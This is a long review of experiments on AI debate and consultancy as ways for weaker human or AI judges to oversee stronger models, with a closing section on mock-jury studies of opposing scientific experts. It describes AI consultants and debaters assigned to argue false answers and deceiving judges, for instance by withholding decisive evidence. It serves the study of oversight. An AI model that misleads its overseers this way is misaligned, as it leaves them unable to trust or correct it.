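When people did the arguing, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good). When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the p-value stayed barely below the usual 5% threshold. They also added consultancy partway through the project, after some participants had changed, so the comparison wasn't cleanly randomised. The result is encouraging, but a single experiment of this size could be misleading.

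The judges' scores look worse than their accuracy. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge outscored someone who said 50% and stopped immediately. In the other three, the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what the judges had learned. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, usually because they hid the key evidence and the judge failed to get it out of them. This happened in 52% of all the consultancies that judges got wrong. The judge had to guess what to ask for, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote the evidence. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with four for consultancies.

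When GPT-4 was the speaker, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference no larger than chance would produce. GPT-4 was bad at lying, which made its consultancies easier to judge, but it was also bad at debating. The two sides in its debates together quoted only 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what the GPT-4 debaters quoted was repetition. Judges gave the GPT-4 debaters 1.6 out of five for engaging with their opponent's points and the human debaters 2.5.

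### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Each debate lasted three rounds. At each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy that couldn't see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The 21 human judges practised for weeks before the main test, in which they made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

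The human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the questions and answers. A language model judge was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time under the same conditions. Its 48% is close to what guessing would give, so the model probably didn't remember the stories from its training.

Letting the human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. This is surprising, since the lay judges in OpenAI's informal debates had seemed to need to ask questions. Perhaps judges are less likely to misunderstand what the debaters are arguing about when the question is about a short story.

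The result that gave the paper its title came from a tournament between 20 AI debaters, which differed in the underlying model and in how hard the researchers had pushed it to be persuasive. A model judged the matches. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so that a debater couldn't do well just by getting the easier answers. From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

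1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

They also rated each debater separately for its performances with true and with false answers. All did better with true answers, and the difference tended to be bigger for more persuasive debaters. If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the truth, the honest copy should win 64% of debates between two copies of that model. If the advantage grows to 200 points as the model becomes more persuasive, the honest copy's share should rise to 76%. When Khan and colleagues had models debate themselves on new questions, judges were indeed more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because they improved more at defending false answers than true ones.

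This is some of the best evidence for the optimists' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these debaters. But choosing the best of 16 attempts is only mild optimisation, and the underlying model affected persuasiveness more than this selection did. The more persuasive debaters may just have been better at finding the right passage. All of them had also been trained to be honest and sometimes conceded when given a false answer to defend, so they may have been poor liars. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues later found a similar but weaker trend over a wider range of tasks, again with model judges.

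Khan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with human judges, using two less persuasive debaters. Accuracy fell, as expected. The two debaters gave very similar results, although model judges had rated them far apart. People and language models seem to be persuaded by somewhat different things, so a ranking of debaters by one may not hold for the other.

### How much of the gap debate closes

The later experiments report enough data to calculate the share of the gap closed. The first two rows below use results from Michael and colleagues, and the last two use results from Khan and colleagues.

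| Speakers and judges | Unaided | Ceiling | Closed by consultancy | Closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, human judges | 50% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-4, human judges | 50% | 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, human judges | 60% | 89–100% | 45–62% | 70–97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, model judge | 48% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

The ceilings are uncertain. Michael and colleagues estimated theirs from the debaters, who thought that about one question in ten was completely arguable and that a few more had the wrong answer marked as correct. Khan and colleagues took theirs, 89%, from QuALITY's own readers rather than testing readers themselves. They expected the true ceiling to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, or (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), but 70% if the ceiling is 100%. Their 60% for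 unaided people also comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder than the main 47.

A bigger problem with the floor is that the unaided judge in such a test sees less information than the judge of a debate, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out. A judge who knows nothing about a story is bound to do better after reading several relevant passages from it, even if the arguments around those passages are worthless. The share of the gap closed therefore measures the combined value of the evidence and the arguments.

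### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better than the earlier ones because they could always go on for another round. Debaters can lie safely in a final statement, but they risk being caught if the judge may continue. This is plausible, and the possibility of another round might deter lying even when the judge doesn't use it. But length alone probably isn't the explanation. Khan and colleagues set a fixed limit of three rounds, but when they tested other lengths, their strongest model judge was no more accurate after six rounds than after one or two. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. Nobody has made the same comparison with human judges.

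Practice may have mattered more. The workers in the one-turn study earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and improved by about four points over time. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues chose their judges after a training phase, partly for the quality of the explanations they wrote. But the judges in the two-turn study were also selected and learned how they had done, so practice can't fully explain the difference either.

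The skill of the debaters explains some of the difference between the two later experiments. Judges were about equally accurate after AI consultancy in both (80% and 78%), but after AI debate they were right 78% of the time in one and 88% in the other. The questions and judges also differed, but a debater who keeps repeating the same quotation gives a judge little help, and the stronger debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment used more verified quotations.

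But the most important difference is probably what each team compared. Parrish and colleagues found no sign that arguments help people who already have the quotations and can search the story. The two later teams found that people who can't see the story usually do better with two speakers than with one. Both findings can be true. Neither later team gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so their results don't show whether the judges needed the arguments.

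### Evidence or argument

Khan and colleagues ran that test with a language model as judge. In one version the debaters could only quote, in another they could only argue, and in the usual version they did both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore lowered the judge's accuracy, apparently because free text gives a liar more room to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because they thought debates that included them were more natural for human judges and closer to real use.

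It is unknown whether people would show the same pattern, but there are hints that they might. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The most common reason for judges' mistakes, present in 67% of them, was that the honest debater had used the evidence badly. In 26% of the mistakes, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

A judge who can read the whole text doesn't seem to need a debate. Kenton and colleagues tested models as judges on QuALITY and two other sets of questions with a hidden text. Every judge, including the weakest, was more accurate when it read the text than when it read a debate about it. This suggests that these debates work as imperfect summaries of the text. Debate can still be useful, since it is meant for material that nobody has time to read.

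Judges' accuracy depends on more than the amount of evidence they see. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. Having someone on each side choose what to show helped. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that would ruin the case, but an opponent will show it to the judge. The researchers also suggest that claims in a debate gain credibility when the opponent doesn't refute them, so honest debaters need to prove less.

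Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried to separate these effects. They used QuALITY with small AI debaters and a stronger model as judge, and moved from consultancy to debate in stages:

- With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, accuracy rose to 72%.
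- When the judge read both consultants side by side, it rose to 75%.
- In a debate, where each side could also see and answer what the other had said, it was 77%.

Seven of the nine points therefore came from hearing both sides, before either could reply to the other. The other two may not have come from the replies either, because the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants differently. One-round debates, which left no room for replies, helped the judge as much as two-round debates.

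*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports much the same result on programming and logic puzzles, again with an AI model as judge but with nothing hidden from it. One model proposed a solution and another said whether it agreed and why. This helped the judge with three of the five pairs of models tested, but removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent criticism. Elasky and colleagues think some of the gain in the QuALITY experiments comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking, because the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

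The original argument for debate depends on refutation, but in the experiments with AI debaters, nearly all of the benefit came from the opening statements. The debaters may have been bad at refuting each other. People are better at it, and Michael and colleagues found that 25% of the mistakes in human debates involved a judge who had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. But no experiment with human judges has yet measured how much replies help when the judge has no access to the story.

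The judge still has to assess an argument. In the alien ship example, the quotation was genuine and both sides used it, so the judge had to decide whether displeased masters are likely to be bounty hunters. That takes only ordinary knowledge of how people talk and how stories work, and the sceptics never denied that people can make such judgements.

Verified quotations also prevent a dishonest debater from inventing a different story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them the judge would have no way to detect the invention. They expect practical versions of debate to need some equivalent, such as trusted documents, experimental data or a program that the judge can run. But a debater can't quote knowledge that comes from long experience. Even when a relevant passage exists, the judge may not understand it, which is why Kenton and colleagues wanted tests in which the debaters are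 more skilled than the judge and don't just have more to read.

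## Experiments in which the judge lacks expertise

Few experiments have tested debate with human judges who lack knowledge of the field, rather than just access to a text. OpenAI used such judges in its physics debates but did not measure the judges' accuracy.

### Debates about Concorde, fusion and mirror molecules

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes, and mirror molecules (mirror images of natural biological molecules). Each question offered a true statement and a false one. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the flights proved unviable.

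Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, debated each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges had no source text, and only those in the consultancy condition could ask questions. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507, after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check, and some others to balance the groups. Each person judged only one exchange.

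Before reading anything, the judges stated a general belief about the subject, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Roughly half held the false belief. Each debater had to argue from the general belief that matched its statement. The dishonest debater in the supersonic debate therefore had to say things like "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist" and deny that Concorde was a working airliner.

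Ninety-two judges answered a question before and after reading a debate; 38 were right before it and 53 after. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests the researchers ran). Among the 80 judges who questioned a consultant, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. The consultants changed the minds of 34 judges, more than the debaters did, but moved them to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one.

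The 95% confidence interval around the final accuracy of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so it includes the 50% that judges would get by guessing. The test shows that the judges improved, but not that they ended above chance.

The debate group also had more room to improve. Before reading anything, judges with the false general belief picked the right statement 20% of the time in the debate condition and 37.5% of the time in the consultancy condition. If we compare only final accuracy, debate is 9 points higher, with an interval from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher.

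Two other groups in the experiment give a better estimate. Both read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, one group with other people and the other with AI models.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
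| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The three groups together started close to 50%, so guessing can't explain their improvement. The interval around their final accuracy is about 53% to 64%, which excludes chance, though it should be slightly wider because some judges answered the same question. Debate probably raised accuracy by about ten points, not the sixteen in the headline result.

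### Who changed their minds

Across the three debate groups, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among judges with the true general belief and from 28% to 44% among judges with the false one. The judges with the false belief improved more, but random changes of answer would have produced nearly as many corrections. Of these 143 judges, 45 changed their answer, and 34 of the changes were corrections. Since 72% of the group had started with the wrong answer, about 32 of 45 random changes would have been corrections.

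The judges with the true belief did much better than chance. Thirty-eight of them changed their answer, and 24 of those changes were corrections, compared with about 13 expected by chance. This may be partly because the debaters argued from the general beliefs, so someone who already knew that supersonic airliners existed could see from the debate which statement fitted.

The same process would have pulled judges with the false belief towards the false statement. Good arguments may therefore have helped these judges too, but their belief may have cancelled out the benefit. They were still slightly less accurate than a coin toss after a debate in which a strong AI model argued the honest side. This fits the sceptics' point about belief bias, but it doesn't show that these judges couldn't tell which arguments were better.

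It's also doubtful that these questions require much expertise. Anybody can understand that Concorde carried passengers once they see good evidence. The judges lacked facts, and unlike the judges of the hidden stories, they had no verified quotations to supply them. That makes the task harder in one way, but lacking facts is different from lacking the training to follow an argument about plasma physics. Carro and colleagues describe the questions as structurally simple, and no experts in the ten fields checked the statements.

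In addition, the more optimistic side was nearly always right. For all ten subjects, the true general belief is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one is that they haven't or can't. A judge who always believed the more optimistic speaker would have done very well. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do against an AI system that falsely claims a success, which is the more worrying case if the claim is that a model is safe.

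The rules probably also made lying harder than it needed to be. Under looser rules, a dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only why the Americans restricted it. Even with these advantages for the honest side, about four in ten judges ended up with the wrong answer.

### Confidence, related questions and panels

Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, raised their average confidence in their answers from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68.

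Judges' confidence was still informative after debate. In the combined debate and discussion data, judges were right 61.3% of the time, but 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard hesitant verdicts. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy, to 75.0%, and left only 28% of the verdicts. Rewarding a debater only when the judge is sure is also risky, because training would then favour whatever makes judges sure, and the consultancy result shows that this needn't be the truth.

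The researchers also tested whether a debate helps judges answer a related question. After the debate about American policy, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 judges in this condition were right 50.6% of the time on the original question before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the related question after it. The interval around 58.4% is 49% to 67%, which again includes chance.

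Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the original question. But with so few people, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction. And a judge who has learned from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer the second question. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that skill at judging carries over from aviation to medicine.

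To study panels, the researchers sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, these figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%. The last figure is the study's best result for human judges, though it is only slightly better than a single judge's. It is also about what jury theory predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will have a correct majority 63% of the time.

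With simple majority voting, the panels were right 83% of the time after the debate when most members held the true general belief, and 42% of the time when most held the false one. Voting can cancel out mistakes that judges make independently, but not a misconception that most of them share.

Judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate with each other (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Judges who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. The discussions were short (three to ten minutes for the all-human groups), so longer ones might still help.

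### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposing beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. From a survey of 650 Americans, they selected as judges 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

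OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. The researchers gave it a collection of web sources to cite, including unreliable ones that supported the false answers. Judges could respond in each of the three rounds. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | All judges | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
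| Consultant who agrees with the judge | 60.0% → 61.3% | 61.3% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 63.2% |
| Consultant who disagrees with the judge | 62.8% → 58.7% | 65.5% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 65.4% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Hearing from a consultant who disagreed with them made mainstream judges much less accurate but sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about a pandemic are also slower to trust a confident AI adviser, but the experiment didn't test this.

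Debate helped the mainstream judges largely by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The reported figures imply that, in debates, they corrected about 43% of their initial errors and abandoned about 13% of their initially correct answers. That is a better record than in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, perhaps because the debaters here could cite sources or because the judges could take part.

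Rahman and colleagues didn't assign judges to debate and consultancy at random, which makes their comparison of the two less reliable. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better group with more practice, which could account for some of debate's ten-point advantage in final accuracy. The improvement from before to after each debate is more reliable evidence because it compares judges with themselves, but good judges may gain more from a debate than ordinary people would.

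Sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges before they read any arguments (62.0% against 64.2% in the debates). Most of the claims apparently had little to do with what divided the two groups. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory, for example, may have no view on antibodies in men. So the study shows that debate can help people who hold false beliefs about a subject, but it is weaker evidence that debate can overcome those beliefs when they bear directly on the answer.

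The judges' stated probabilities also became slightly more accurate after debate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only a little better than that after debate, and did worse after consultancy.

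The gains in both experiments are much smaller than those from the hidden stories. If an expert would have answered every question correctly, debate closed about 20% of the gap between unaided and expert accuracy in the three groups on technology, or (58.6 − 48.5) / (100 − 48.5), and about 19% on COVID-19. With the hidden stories, it closed at least 66% of the gap for human judges. The comparison is rough because the questions, debaters and judges all differ, and the quotations alone would give the judge of a hidden story some help. But sceptics would predict a difference in this direction.

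### Law, medicine and an invented language

The experiment whose questions come closest to a real expertise gap used only part of the debate procedure. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person chose between two answers to one question on each topic, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answers. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had arranged the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

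Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer, both written by an AI model. This resembles the opening round of a debate, but neither side replied to the other. Participants' unaided accuracy was 55%. After they questioned the model, accuracy was 73% for those who had read the arguments and 69% for those who hadn't. The arguments had no significant overall benefit. Participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's own answer.

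Deferring to a model that is usually right is hard to beat, but it can't catch the model's mistakes. A supervisor needs above all to notice when the model is wrong, and the paired arguments seemed to help with this. Participants who had read them followed the model less readily and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Across both groups, participants' final answers were right in only 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong.

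The researchers read those 72 conversations to see how people had managed it. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the participants had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by asking about different parts of the problem, or both. This modestly supports the optimists. A person who knows no contract law can notice that an adviser has said two incompatible things, and trust the adviser less. It is unclear whether this would work against a more consistent model, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5.

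Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had scored higher than both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia's team thinks some of the success came from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy could produce a high score without anyone judging an argument, and it would stop working once models knew everything their judges did. In the second experiment that Recchia's team ran, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

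### What AI judges can and can't add

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weak AI model as the judge and a stronger one as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions in fields such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, without hiding any text from the judge. The results depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone, but the weakest judge did worse, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. For another weak judge, the difference was no larger than chance could explain. Debate might therefore work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to use what they say.

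Elasky and colleagues found that where a critic helped the judge with programming and logic puzzles, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections. The two judges who got no benefit had critics who were no better at this than they were, and these judges also stopped checking. One of them worked through the problem itself in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in less than a third when there was one. It treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. People might do the same, and a layperson often can't check an expert's objection even if they want to.

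Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the smaller models were much more accurate when the honest argument came first, so they were responding partly to the order of the arguments.

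These results can't replace evidence from people. The larger models already knew most of the answers, whereas people's unaided accuracy was close to 50%. To imitate misinformed judges, the researchers had to instruct the models to hold a false belief, and a model that sticks to that belief may just be following instructions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study that also used an AI judge, acknowledges that such a judge may be a poor substitute for a person where prior beliefs matter.

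An AI judge can also match people's average accuracy without reaching the same verdicts. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o as judge was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, but the two agreed on only 67.9% of the debates. They would have agreed on about 58% if their mistakes had been unrelated. A debater trained to win over the model would therefore be learning from a judge whose mistakes often differ from people's.

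## Jurors faced with opposing scientific experts

Courts have long asked laypeople to do what a debate judge does. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand wondered how a jury could choose between two experts when it needed experts only because it lacked their knowledge. Jurors are like Goldman's novice, except that they have to reach a verdict.

*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews the research on how jurors cope with opposing scientific experts and describes the trials over whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and some for Monsanto, the manufacturer, and one of the judges said there was credible evidence on both sides. Because nobody can say whether such verdicts are right or wrong, psychologists run mock trials in which they write the scientific evidence themselves and so know how good it is.

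### Telling good science from bad, or trusting all of it less

In a typical mock trial experiment, volunteers read a transcript or watch a recording, give a verdict and rate the expert. The expert's study is sound in some versions and seriously flawed in others. The researchers also vary the safeguards against flawed science, such as cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science away from juries, and argued that these safeguards would limit the harm if some got through.

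A safeguard such as cross-examination can make jurors more sensitive to quality, or it can just make them more sceptical. Suppose they rate the sound study at 70 out of 100 and the flawed one at 60. If cross-examination lowers the flawed study to 35 and the sound one stays at 70, jurors have become better at telling them apart. If it lowers both ratings by 25 points, jurors trust experts less but are no better at telling the studies apart. An experiment that includes only the flawed study can't distinguish these results, because its rating falls from 60 to 35 in both cases.

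General scepticism can change the outcome of a trial because one side has the burden of proof, but it doesn't help a debate judge who has to pick one of two answers. If the judge's trust in both debaters falls equally, the verdict will depend more on what the judge already believed.

### What cross-examination and opposing experts do

The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has run many of these experiments and summarises them in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert gave students a case about a hostile workplace. They varied whether the expert's research measured what it was supposed to measure, and whether it had superficial marks of quality, such as general acceptance by other scientists. The superficial marks affected the students' opinion of the evidence, but the quality of the measurement didn't. Cross-examination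 didn't make the students more sensitive to the quality of the measurement.

To test the effect of opposing experts, Levett and Kovera (2008) gave members of the public a written trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either good or poor. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who also addressed the defence expert's methods. Hans reports that the jurors noticed the difference between good and poor research, but that an opposing expert didn't help them notice it. Instead, an opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good, and more likely to convict, whether or not the opponent discussed the other expert's methods.

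This result is discouraging for debate, which relies on the judge responding to what a critic says and not merely to the presence of a critic. Later work by the same researchers may explain this. Hearing a second expert disagree made jurors doubt that scientists generally accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts.

Some flaws are also hard for laypeople to see. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) looked at three: a missing control group, a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) and bias introduced by the experimenter's expectations. According to Kovera's summary, jurors failed to recognise these problems. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), a similar experiment with 223 members of the public, found that participants rated a study without a control group lower than a sound one, but did not do the same for a study with a confound or experimenter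 bias. In an American survey that Hans cites, 60% of adults could identify the value of a control group. Many jurors would therefore need someone to explain even that flaw.

### Results that seem to point the other way

Hans contrasts Levett and Kovera's result with two more recent ones. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates was less effective. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) found that a defence expert who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, where the prosecution relied on invalid hair comparisons, an opposing expert led to more acquittals, while instructions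 from the judge had no effect.

These experiments show that jurors listen to opposing experts, but they are weaker evidence that jurors can tell when an opposing expert is right. In the hair comparison trial, for example, the prosecution's evidence was always invalid, so a juror who had become suspicious of all experts would also have acquitted.

Two experiments provide better evidence of sensitivity. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group. Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert did help jurors tell sound evidence from flawed evidence when a visual demonstration took them through each flaw and showed how it undermined the other expert's conclusion. But cross-examination failed again in a 2019 experiment about unreliable psychological tests. The two successes fit the view that laypeople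 need someone to break the dispute into steps they can follow, though two experiments are limited evidence.

### Two experts, one of them with the better study

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) probably describes the mock trial most like a debate. The researchers sorted 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a case about a worker who blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Each side's expert presented a study on rats. The better study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study and which actor presented it.

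All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials and pay. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors in that half rated both experts' credibility at about 4.5 out of 6 before deliberating. Afterward, they gave 5.1 to the expert with the sound study and 3.5 to the other. In the juries that hadn't heard about the flaws, the final ratings were 4.8 and 4.4. The criticism therefore made jurors better at distinguishing between the experts, not just more suspicious, but only after they had deliberated.

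The verdicts are less reassuring. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better science. About a fifth failed to agree within half an hour, which means that roughly as many juries united behind the weaker study as behind the stronger one. (The paper's averages for individual verdicts look much better than this, and it is hard to see how to reconcile the two.)

About 80% of what jurors said about the experts concerned the substance of their testimony. But juries were more likely to reach the right verdict when a larger share of their comments were about things like credentials and pay, which the researchers had made irrelevant to whose science was better. Jurors who already favoured the better expert seem to have used these points to win others over. The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.048). If it is right, irrelevant points helped juries reach the right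 verdict, and a liar could use the same kind of point.

The design also could not distinguish jurors who believed every criticism from jurors who understood what a control group is for, because the lawyers criticised the methods of only the flawed study. In a debate, the dishonest side would attack the sound study as well, and the judge would have to tell real flaws from invented ones.

### When jurors can't follow the testimony

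Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, used an earlier version of the PCB case to study what jurors do when the science is hard to understand. They showed 54 people an hour-long video with an expert on each side and no cross-examination. The plaintiff's expert always presented the same evidence, but he said "liver disease" in some versions and "hepatomegaly" in others. His credentials also varied. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, and in others his record was more modest. The defence expert always used technical language and had impressive credentials.

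Afterwards, the jurors estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the man's illness:

| Plaintiff's expert | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive credentials | 96% | 53% |
| Modest credentials | 49% | 70% |

Credentials nearly doubled the estimate when the language was technical. When it was plain, the expert with the modest record did slightly better, though this difference could be chance. The effect of credentials depended on the language (p < 0.001).

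The verdict results are less reliable. When the testimony was technical, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if his expert had impressive credentials and 64% if the expert didn't. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but the groups had only 12 and 16 people. The whole numbers closest to those percentages are 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, for which the same test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The experiment should be repeated with more people before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

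The jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions correctly. Nearly all the questions were about the experts' evidence, so the jurors had taken in a good deal of it. They may still have been unable to judge its quality, which was Hardwig's complaint about studies of the mass media.

A judge can't use this shortcut when the debaters are copies of one model. That removes one source of error, but it doesn't help the judge follow the arguments. Cooper and colleagues wonder what other cues their jurors would have used without it, such as an expert's smile or clothing. The plain-language result suggests that an easy remedy is to require debaters to write so that the judge can understand them. An honest debater already has a reason to write clearly, but a dishonest one may prefer to be obscure.

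### Judges and lawyers do little better

Trial judges hear experts more often than jurors do, but they usually have no more scientific training. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about the criteria in the *Daubert* decision. Only around one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could in principle prove a theory wrong), and about the same share showed a clear understanding of error rates.

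Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The quality of the research made no difference to their decisions. When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers the same materials, 95% said they would try to have the testimony excluded. They planned to do so whether the study was good or bad, and they questioned the good study's methods as often as the bad one's. This is understandable, since a lawyer's job is to win, but a debater who objects to everything gives the judge very little information.

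Experience weighing testimony evidently doesn't teach people to assess research methods. That counts against the idea that judging arguments is a skill that doesn't depend on the subject, although these studies tested judges and lawyers on written materials rather than a live dispute.

### What real jurors do

Real jurors take the substance of expert testimony more seriously than Cooper's experiment might suggest. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials, who said they weighed both the expert and what the expert said. People don't always know what persuaded them, so records of what jurors do are more informative. Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. They asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience and a third were about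 causation. Recordings of their deliberations also show that jurors tried to work out whether the experts were right, and that those who understood the evidence best helped the others.

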